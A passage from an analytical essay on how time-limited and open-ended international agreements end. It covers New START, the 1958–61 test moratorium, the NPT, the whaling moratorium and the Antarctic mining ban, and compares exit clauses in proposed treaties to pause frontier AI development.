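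Talks made no progress for most of the year. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said the United States and Russia were holding no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In September, the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported American interest in tactical weapons, which New START had never covered.

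Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. They restored no limits. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that they set no timetable for the talks and did not mention an arms-reduction agreement. These accounts describe plans, readiness and diplomacy, and none reports strategic deployments above the old ceilings. Without data exchanges, however, outsiders might be slow to notice a small increase.

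The theory of repeated games offers an explanation for this restraint. The rivalry continued after the treaty ended, so each side could still respond to an increase by the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began to expand its deployed force, Russia could add warheads faster. Money and shipyard time also limit how fast either side can expand its forces.

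A country that adds 400 warheads in March gains little if its rival adds 400 by the following spring. New START therefore supports the idea that a deadline does limited harm when the other side can still respond, but it cannot show how governments would behave if the first to move might win permanently, as with interstellar probes.

### Why states choose limited terms

Spain accepted a truce because it wouldn't accept a permanent peace on the available terms, and the expiry dates in the Iran agreement were among the concessions needed to reach any agreement. Parties often set an end date because they can't agree on permanent terms. To know how an end date affects an agreement, we first have to ask why the parties chose it.

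The political scientist Barbara Koremenos treats a limited term as a form of insurance. Her model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) concerns states that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how it will divide the gains. A permanent agreement might lock one of them into a bad bargain, whereas a limited term lets them see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. The less they know about the division beforehand, the more attractive a limited term becomes, provided that renegotiation does not take too much time and effort. If outside events make the agreement's own effects hard to identify, the first term should be longer to give the parties time to learn.

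*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tested the argument on a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a limited term when they faced more uncertainty of this kind. Many end dates are thus meant to make cooperation last. Parties can also drop the date once they have learned enough, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

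The Twelve Years' Truce shows where such insurance can fail. Suppose an agreement yields 10 a year, and each of two parties could get 3 without it. They expect to receive 5 each, but the division turns out to be 8 and 2. The loser will leave unless it gets at least 3, which the winner can give it and still keep 7. Now suppose the winner's gains have also made it stronger, so that it could get 7.5 without an agreement, while the loser still believes it could get 3. Together they would need 10.5 to stay, but the agreement yields only 10. Renegotiation works if the agreement has merely enriched one side, but it may be impossible if the agreement has also changed what each side could take by force.

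In a long reflection, a short first term would let the parties find out whether the pause favoured anyone. They would have to find this out before the favoured party had gained much power from the pause, so a review after five years might work, but one after fifty would be too late.

### Do agreements with end dates break down because of the date?

Comparing agreements with and without end dates could be badly misleading, because parties that distrust each other may be more likely to choose short terms. Suppose 200 pairs of states sign agreements, and having an end date has no effect on whether an agreement breaks down. Half the pairs distrust each other, and half of their agreements break down. The other pairs trust each other, and a tenth of their agreements break down.

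| Pairs | Choose an end date | Of these, break down | Choose no date | Of these, break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 distrustful | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 trusting | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All 200 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

Agreements with an end date fail more than twice as often in this example, but it would be a mistake to blame the date. The bias can also run the other way. A party that fears decline may insist on an early exit and then keep the agreement because it has one, as Spain perhaps did. If such parties would otherwise have broken the agreement, end dates could be preventing breaches even though agreements that have them look weak.

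In principle, there are enough ceasefires to provide useful evidence. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues have compiled a dataset of more than 2,000 from civil wars between 1989 and 2020. But there seems to be no good count of how many ceasefires with an expiry date fail before, on or after that date. Such a count would be difficult to interpret anyway. Some ceasefires cover only a religious holiday or a relief operation, and if fighting resumes after they expire, nobody has broken the agreement. Others start at a week and are renewed repeatedly, so a researcher has to decide whether to count a ceasefire renewed ten times as one long ceasefire or eleven short ones.

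When agreements break down would be more informative than how often they fail overall. If 30-day ceasefires had a constant 2 per cent chance of collapse each day, about 45 per cent would collapse before the end, and only about 7.5 per cent of those collapses would fall in the last three days. If a third of real collapses came in those three days, distrust alone would not be a good explanation, because distrust is present from the start. A cluster in the first few days would suggest that the parties had never meant to comply. Parties losing strength would be harder to detect this way, since each would act when its own position began to weaken.

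Researchers can also compare agreements between parties with similar prospects. Page Fortna did this for another question in *Peace Time* (2004), a study of ceasefires between states after the Second World War. She accounted for conditions that make renewed war more likely, such as a history of conflict between the two sides, and found that peace still tended to last longer with measures like demilitarized zones and outside monitoring. A similar study of end dates would need agreements whose length did not depend on how far the parties trusted each other. The closest cases would be agreements whose length negotiators had copied from a standard form or a domestic law had imposed.

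## The record of open-ended agreements and those that end by consent

In theory, removing the end date from a pause weakens the last-period effect but does little to reassure a party that is losing ground. Four agreements show what happened in practice. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 lost its end date and had no procedure for ending. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, replaced a first term of 25 years with an indefinite one. Governments can vote to end the moratorium on commercial whaling and the ban on mining in Antarctica, but a minority can block the change.

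### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that Soviet tests were continuing. The Soviet tests soon stopped, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then refrained from testing under parallel promises, without a treaty or inspectors.

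The American promise ran until 31 October 1959, and the United States extended it by two months. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records why the talks had stalled. Experts from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system in 1958, but American underground explosions that October showed it would detect less than they had thought. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests, and the Soviet government refused.

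On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American commitment not to test would end in two days (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The United States would then be free to resume testing but would announce its intention first, and it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. From January 1960, therefore, the pause had no end date, no agreed procedure for leaving it and no agreed limit on preparations.

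The pause lasted another 20 months without an end date, six months longer than it had lasted with one. But the Soviet Union was preparing for it to end. Between November 1958 and August 1961 it built a large test area on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric explosions of up to about 100 megatons, according to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005). The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that tunnelling for underground tests began there in 1960. The tunnels are weaker evidence than the atmospheric test area of a plan to break the moratorium, because the Soviet Union would also have needed them if the talks had produced a ban on atmospheric tests alone.

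The U.S. State Department's intelligence estimate *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) dates the decision to resume to late July 1961, many months after preparations had begun. It attributes the decision mainly to Soviet weapons designers' growing list of things to test, especially for missile defence, and to Western firmness over Berlin. Analysts wrote it within a week of the first explosion and had to guess at Soviet motives. They thought Soviet leaders had probably expected in the spring that the United States would soon resume testing and take the blame. If so, they already put the continuation probability low, and the last-period effect could operate without a fixed end date.

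France, which had never joined the moratorium, added to the pressure by testing its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government cited French tests when it announced that it would resume testing, and it could argue that its promise had depended on Western restraint. The United States called the resumption a breach, although 20 months earlier it had declared itself free to test. Because the moratorium had no agreed exit rule, each government could define defection in its own favor.

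### What readiness was worth

The Soviet series began on 1 September 1961. By November the Soviet Union had carried out 24 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya with a total yield of 86.2 megatons, compared with 16.2 megatons from the same number of tests there in 1958. The official yield of the largest test, on 30 October, is 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues prefer a figure of 58.

President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests took much longer to prepare. In an address published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he scheduled them for late April, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began. He said that the United States had carried out 20 tests of about one megaton or more before the moratorium, and that the Soviet Union had carried out 30, including 14 that autumn. By those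 figures, the Soviet Union went from four tests behind to ten ahead in two months.

The number of tests exaggerates the military gain. Kennedy said that the series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. It had produced data that Soviet laboratories could use for two or three years, and he feared what a further series might achieve if the West did not respond. He was justifying American tests, so he had reason to stress the danger, but according to Time, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe also concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up. The United States could still respond, and did so with a large series of its own in 1962.

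The United States could have tried to stay equally ready. The day after Eisenhower's announcement, Bankhardt (1959) was drafting a statement for the Atomic Energy Commission about its readiness, because people had begun to ask. Kennedy later said that his government had studied permanent readiness and found it impossible. He said that good scientists, particularly in a free society, would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely. If he was right, an open-ended pause favours governments that can order people to keep working in secret. A fixed deadline would at least tell everyone when to be ready.

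Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure on both sides to test. Afterwards, Kennedy wanted inspections to cover preparations for tests as well as explosions, and in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) he ruled out another indefinite moratorium. The treaty he signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It had no end date, but any party could leave on three months' notice.

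### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT came into force in 1970. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals while they negotiated in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Article X, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not include an option to end the treaty, and it did not specify what would happen if neither kind of extension won a majority.

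The NPT Review and Extension Conference met in New York in April 1995. Its *Final Document* (1995) lists 111 sponsors of a Canadian proposal to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The treaty had 178 parties, so 90 votes would have been enough to adopt the proposal. Indonesia and 13 other states, including Iran and North Korea, proposed successive 25-year terms instead. Mexico submitted a third proposal.

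Canada's side had the votes but bargained anyway. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, explain that many developing countries feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons for ever without having to answer to anyone. A vote every 25 years gave these countries some leverage, and they wanted something in return for giving it up. They obtained three things:

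- a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in the three years before each one;
- a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons;
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Arab states, led by Egypt, had made the extension depend on progress over Israel's nuclear programme. According to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, they say they agreed because of the resolution. The Acronym Institute judged that without the accompanying decisions, perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to accept the extension. The conference then adopted it without a vote, declaring that a majority supported it.

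In the models of exit rules, a minority that cannot block a vote has nothing to bargain with. Here the minority could still withdraw from the treaty or enforce it half-heartedly, which probably explains why the majority made concessions to win its consent. Either option would have hurt the majority, because an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons needs nearly everyone to take part.

The majority mostly offered promises in return for the extension. Rauf and Johnson called the decisions "interlinked but not conditional", so the extension would stand even if the nuclear powers did little to carry out the others. A comprehensive test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. There is still no treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk a great deal since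 1995, though mainly because the United States and Russia chose to retire weapons. Under Indonesia's proposal, the other states could have used a second extension vote in 2020 to press for more.

The review process has also disappointed them. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, after failures in 2015 and 2022 over other regional disputes. According to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026), negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START. The treaty stays in force whether or not a review succeeds, so the states that want faster disarmament can protest a failed review but cannot let the treaty lapse.

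### The NPT's withdrawal clause

A state may leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe those events, but nobody has to approve its reasons. The withdrawal clause does not specify whether a departing state may keep nuclear equipment and material that it acquired as a member.

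North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the other members have never formally settled whether it has left. A party to a long reflection could use a similar withdrawal clause to learn from shared research and then leave shortly before launching.

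Some Iranian politicians also want to withdraw from the treaty. In March 2026, during American and Israeli attacks on the country, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that one of them cited Article X and another said the treaty had failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to the board in September. A senior lawmaker was still demanding withdrawal in mid-November, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Neither bill amounted to the formal notice that the treaty requires.

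The treaty's members extended it indefinitely, which spared them from having to decide every 25 years whether to keep it. A state that comes to think membership is dangerous still has a reason to leave, and it is now harder to predict when it might. Yet in more than half a century, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. A state need give only three months' notice, but if it leaves it can expect sanctions, suspicion from its neighbours and perhaps an attack.

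### The whaling moratorium

The whaling convention of 1946 created the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, one vote more than the 24 it needed. The clause that set the zero limits also required a full assessment by 1990, when the commission would consider setting other limits.

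This was a review date, and the moratorium would not lapse if the review produced no decision. The catch limits stay at zero until three-quarters of those voting agree to change them, so a little over a quarter of the votes can preserve the moratorium. In 1994 the commission accepted a cautious method its scientists had developed for calculating catch limits, but never used it because members could not agree on inspection and other safeguards. A long reflection meant to end once a scientific test was passed could stall in the same way if the parties still had to vote on what to do next.

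Many members had also come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, although the convention's stated purpose in its preamble was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. These members resemble Hanson's group that learns to love the pause, though much of their opposition was older than the moratorium. Both supporters and opponents of whaling encouraged friendly states to join, and membership grew from about 40 in 1982 to 89 in 2018. In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. It had no legal effect, but the vote suggests that a simple majority rule might have endangered the moratorium.

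Japan already had a partial way out of the moratorium, because the convention lets governments issue permits for killing whales for research, and Japan took hundreds a year this way. Japan had also objected to the moratorium in time to be exempt, as Norway did, but it withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to fishing in American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the convention in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation about the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

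These arrangements became less useful to Japan. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, and Japan had to replace it with a smaller one. The American threat had stopped being effective long before, because the United States no longer allocated fish in its waters to foreign fleets. In September 2018 Japan proposed a new committee for sustainable whaling and a way to set catch limits by simple majority. The proposal was defeated by 41 votes to 27. At the same turnout, Japan would have needed 51 votes to lift the moratorium.

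On 26 December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave. The convention allows a member to withdraw on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January, so Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Domestic politics mattered too, since leading politicians in the governing party represented whaling towns. But the blocked vote gave the government a strong argument that it would never get its way by staying.

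Japan's departure damaged the restraint on whaling less than one might expect. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and hunted only in its own waters. It set a quota of 383 whales for 2020, down from the more than 600 a year that its research permits had covered. Whales elsewhere remained protected, whereas a single party that left a long reflection to launch self-replicating probes might undo the restraint for everyone.

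### The Antarctic mining ban

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement signed in 1991, prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, and the only change after 50 years is that the rules for changing it become easier to use.

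Until then, the ban can change only with the unanimous agreement of the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the states that vote on how to manage the continent. From 2048, any one of them can also call a review conference. Lifting the ban would then require several steps:

1. A majority of all parties to the protocol must vote for the amendment, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
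2. The amendment must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify the amendment, including all 26 of the original ones. With 29 consultative parties, the number in 2025, three-quarters would be only 22, so in practice at least 26 must ratify.

If the conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force three years later, any party may give notice to withdraw from the protocol, and the withdrawal takes effect two years after that notice. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, the earliest withdrawal under this clause would be in 2053. A government whose proposal failed at the conference would not gain the right to withdraw this way.

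This arrangement limits what a hold-out can demand. Any one of the 26 original states can refuse to ratify, but the others can then leave rather than meet its demands. The United States had objected to an earlier draft that would have let a single state keep the ban in place forever, and the withdrawal clause was the compromise. Ratification could well stall. In 1988 the same group of states adopted a convention to regulate Antarctic mining, but it never came into force after Australia and France declined to ratify it.

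Mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive, so governments have had little reason to break the ban. Russia describes its seismic surveys in the Southern Ocean as research, but critics suspect it is already looking for oil. The mistaken belief that the ban expires in 2048 could make such disputes worse by leading governments to prepare for mining.

### What the four cases have in common

| Restraint | How it can end for everyone | How one party can leave | What has happened |
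|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1960–1961 | No agreed procedure | No agreed procedure; the United States promised an announcement | The Soviet Union resumed after 20 months |
| NPT since 1995 | No exit vote; amendments need a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon member | Three months' notice, for reasons it judges itself | North Korea announced its departure |
| Commercial whaling | Three-quarters of votes cast | Notice by 1 January, departure on 30 June | Japan left in 2019 |
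| Antarctic mining | Unanimity, or the review procedure from 2048 | After an adopted amendment stalls for three years, with two years' notice | Nobody has left |

A voting rule that makes a restraint hard to end protects it as long as parties would lose a lot by leaving. Once a party has little to lose, it has reason to leave if it cannot win the vote. The whaling moratorium is the clearest evidence, because Japan's situation changed while the voting rule stayed the same. Japan gave up its legal exemption when the United States could threaten its fishing, and it left after that threat had gone and its research programme had become harder to defend.

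The notice period alone is a poor measure of how much a party loses by leaving an agreement. A state can leave the NPT in half the time that Japan needed to leave the whaling convention, but it risks far more. We also cannot infer the losses from who has stayed, because the claim that parties stay when they would lose a lot by leaving would then be true by definition. We would need to know in advance what a party stood to lose in trade, security or access to technology.

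Four cases cannot establish the pattern, especially since they are well-known agreements rather than a random sample. Only the whaling moratorium shows a party leaving after failing to win an exit vote. The high bar in Antarctica may have lasted because almost nobody wants to mine there, and states may be more willing to accept such a bar when they have little desire to end the restraint. The Soviet decision in 1961 followed a crisis over Berlin that might have ended a moratorium under any rule.

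No party to these agreements could gain a permanent share of a very large prize by leaving. The test moratorium came closest to a race, but its rule was the vaguest of the four, so it provides little evidence of how a high bar would perform in a race.

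## Exit clauses proposed for agreements to limit AI

Several groups have proposed agreements to halt or limit AI development until it is safer, and most have considered how the restrictions would end. Such a pause would be shorter than a long reflection, lasting months or decades instead of centuries. It would also restrict only one technology and could end once that technology was safe enough, even if people still disagreed about humanity's aims. No government has adopted any of these proposals, so they show how drafters plan for the end of an agreement but not how the parties would behave.

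### What earlier treaties offer as a model

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the exit from such an agreement in the most detail. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. They can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would lift the restraint by raising the cap in steps.

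None of the nine treaties Finke surveyed specifies a condition that would end the whole treaty once the parties had met it. The survey covered the START treaty of 1991, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the two agreements that protect the ozone layer. Their exit provisions mostly regulate how a state can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has an unusual safeguard. A state that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict is over. A similar clause could stop a party to a long reflection from leaving in the middle of a crisis.

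The treaties offered no ready-made condition, so Finke proposed four properties that a good one should have. It should be accurate, meaning the parties meet it only when they have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it. The parties should be able to verify that they have met it. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they would rather stay than cheat, and it should have worked in earlier agreements. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives his ratings.

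| What would end or relax the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
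| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It gets the only high rating for accuracy, but a precise test of it could still mislead. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A party eager to resume would prefer a test like the first trial.

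Other exit conditions would let some parties delay the end of a pause. Someone who wanted to prolong it could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the pause could end only after a particular state had joined a global project, that state could prolong it by refusing to join. If the agreement has a fixed time limit, Finke expects developers who doubt that the parties will renew it to spend its last stretch preparing to expand. The agreement might then have to restrict preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

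### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a first term of five years. A new organization, set up at the start, would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would need the parties' approval and would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the pause by two years or to terminate it. Finke does not specify what happens if they can't agree on that either, but the restraint would presumably lapse, since he wants the agreement to end after five years.

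Finke models his proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose the restrictions on the first day and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

This plan weakens the last-period effect in year five but does not remove it. Suppose the parties play a prisoner's dilemma once a year, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. There is a chance *a* that they agree on conditions and the restraint continues, in which case it has a 0.9 chance of lasting each further year. A breach in year five leads to permanent retaliation. Holding back in year five is then worth 3 + 30*a* and defecting is worth 5 + 10*a*, so a party holds back if *a* is at least 0.1. If a lone defector gets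 20 instead of 5, *a* has to be at least 0.85.

In this model, the two-year extension would not help if everyone knew it was the last. Both parties would defect throughout the extra two years, so neither would cooperate in year five to reach them. The extension could help if the parties expected to use the time to agree on conditions.

Some of the last-period effect would also move to a later date. Once the parties had adopted conditions, they could watch one another's progress towards meeting them, and as the end of the restraint approached, they would be more tempted to prepare for it. Raising the cap in steps should reduce this temptation, because a party caught cheating before one step could be excluded from the next. Year five would become a deadline for bargaining, and a party that expected to do well if the restraint lapsed could reject every condition the organization proposed.

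Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. But a member with its own data centres ready could use the same clause, and if nobody reviewed its reasons, it could lawfully leave at any time on four months' notice.

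Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could catch up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers from 1922. That treaty is weak support for omitting an exit, because any party could end it for everyone after a minimum term by giving two years' notice. Finke says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936, the earliest date it allowed.

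### Two proposals that keep the ban until people agree to lift it

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000.

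The Statement makes lifting the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support, but it does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure public support. The institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agreed it was safe. A poll could also test support for resuming development, but parties to an international ban would have to decide which countries' publics to survey. The ban would remain in place if agreement were never reached.

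A much more detailed draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the draft one example of such an agreement. The draft would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, restrict research into better methods and require inspections of large groups of AI chips.

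An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change its rules only by consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A conference would review the agreement every three years. The agreement would have no end date, and a party could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

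| | Finke's recommendation | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the exit | The parties, after a new organization proposes conditions | Not specified | The United States and China, at first |
| Agreement needed | All parties, or a chosen subset | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Consensus of the council |
| If there is no agreement | The restraint apparently lapses after five years | The ban stays | The restrictions stay |
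| How one party can leave | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | Not specified | Twelve months' notice and the loss of its AI infrastructure |

The fallbacks favor opposite sides. Under Finke's plan, a party that wants to resume can wait for the first term to run out. Under the MIRI draft, either council member can prolong the restraint by refusing to agree, much as Hanson feared a minority might do in a long reflection.

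The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the signatory thezvi, reports Dean Ball's objections to the Statement's exit clause. Ball said he would have kept silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but he did not see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. He also thought enforcing the ban would require a global body with dangerous powers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

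Tegmark's reply justifies leaving the details out of a public appeal, but a treaty would need them. If a treaty required "broad consensus" without defining it, and one party resumed development, each party could claim to be right, as the American and Soviet governments did when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

### Why a short pause might end badly

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* why this might leave the world worse off when the pause ended. Chips would keep improving while companies refrained from using them to train bigger models. After the pause, the companies would all rush to use the accumulated computing power, known as a *compute overhang*, and AI would advance in one jump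 instead of gradually. Researchers would have less chance to find problems in weaker systems first.

A longer pause means a larger jump. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by only about 15 per cent in six months, but fourfold in five years and 16-fold in ten. Better training methods would add to this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as training. Their draft would still let companies keep chips for running existing models. They admit that a country with chips might be able to break out quickly, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent it.

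Alexander also objects that if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would lose their lead for nothing. The same would happen to cautious companies within one country if their competitors did not pause. A "surgical" pause is meant to avoid this by starting just before AI becomes dangerous and ending just before the leader's rivals catch up. If China were two years behind, the pause could last slightly less than two years. This proposal takes more account of a declining party than the others discussed here, because it ends while that party is still ahead. But the leader would have to know how close the danger is and how large its lead is, and Alexander doubts that it would know either.

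Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, argues that countries outside an agreement can impose a deadline on it even if the agreement sets none. As those countries caught up, members would face growing pressure to resume development quickly, which would make a gradual exit difficult. She also expects intense conflict among members over when to lift the restrictions, possibly including violence.

### Could a pause become permanent?

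Matthew Barnett argues that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. According to Astral Codex Ten, he cites temporary restrictions that became lasting, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and several on genetic engineering. An indefinite AI pause would either collapse and release a large compute overhang, or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it. The overhang could also delay the exit, since each extra year would make resuming development look more dangerous.

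The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed, and the lasting ban came from a separate treaty in 1963, so nuclear testing is a poor example of a pause that nobody could end. David Manheim, who supports a pause, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a restriction would survive indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. His reply does not address the case where one powerful member benefits from the delay and denies that the restriction has become irrelevant.

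Scher and colleagues defend a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their agreement would allow a halt of decades, though leaders could choose a shorter one. They concede that the agreement may not last as long as necessary. Leaders might fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

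Other critics, who favor slow AI development under international control, complain that the MIRI draft has no good exit plan. They think researchers need to study more capable models, so a ban on building them could delay the safety work needed to lift the ban. Defenders answer that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules once developers make a credible case for safety, and that its members will know more by then than anyone does today.

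Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions: a field of safety research with years of success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The draft does not bind the council to these examples. Leaving the details open is reasonable when so little is known, but it does not settle what the United States and China should do if one accepts a safety case and the other rejects it.

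### Who would lose ground

The United States is the party whose relative position is most likely to decline during an AI pause. Finke estimates that its models are about seven months ahead of China's. Under a common cap, China could catch up to the permitted level while the United States stood still, although an advantage in chips might preserve part of the American lead. Finke considers how the size of the gap at signing would affect the choice of conditions, but not how the gap might change during the pause. His withdrawal clause protects members against an outsider that catches up, and only incidentally protects a member that falls behind another member.

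Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their draft, but accept it because they think a race would be worse. The draft gives the United States a veto, but the United States could not use it to make China agree to resume. If China gained from each year of delay, the United States could only wait or give up its chips and leave. The threat of losing its chips would discourage a party that is losing ground from breaking the agreement, but it might also discourage that party from signing. The Statement on Superintelligence has no provision for parties that lose ground.

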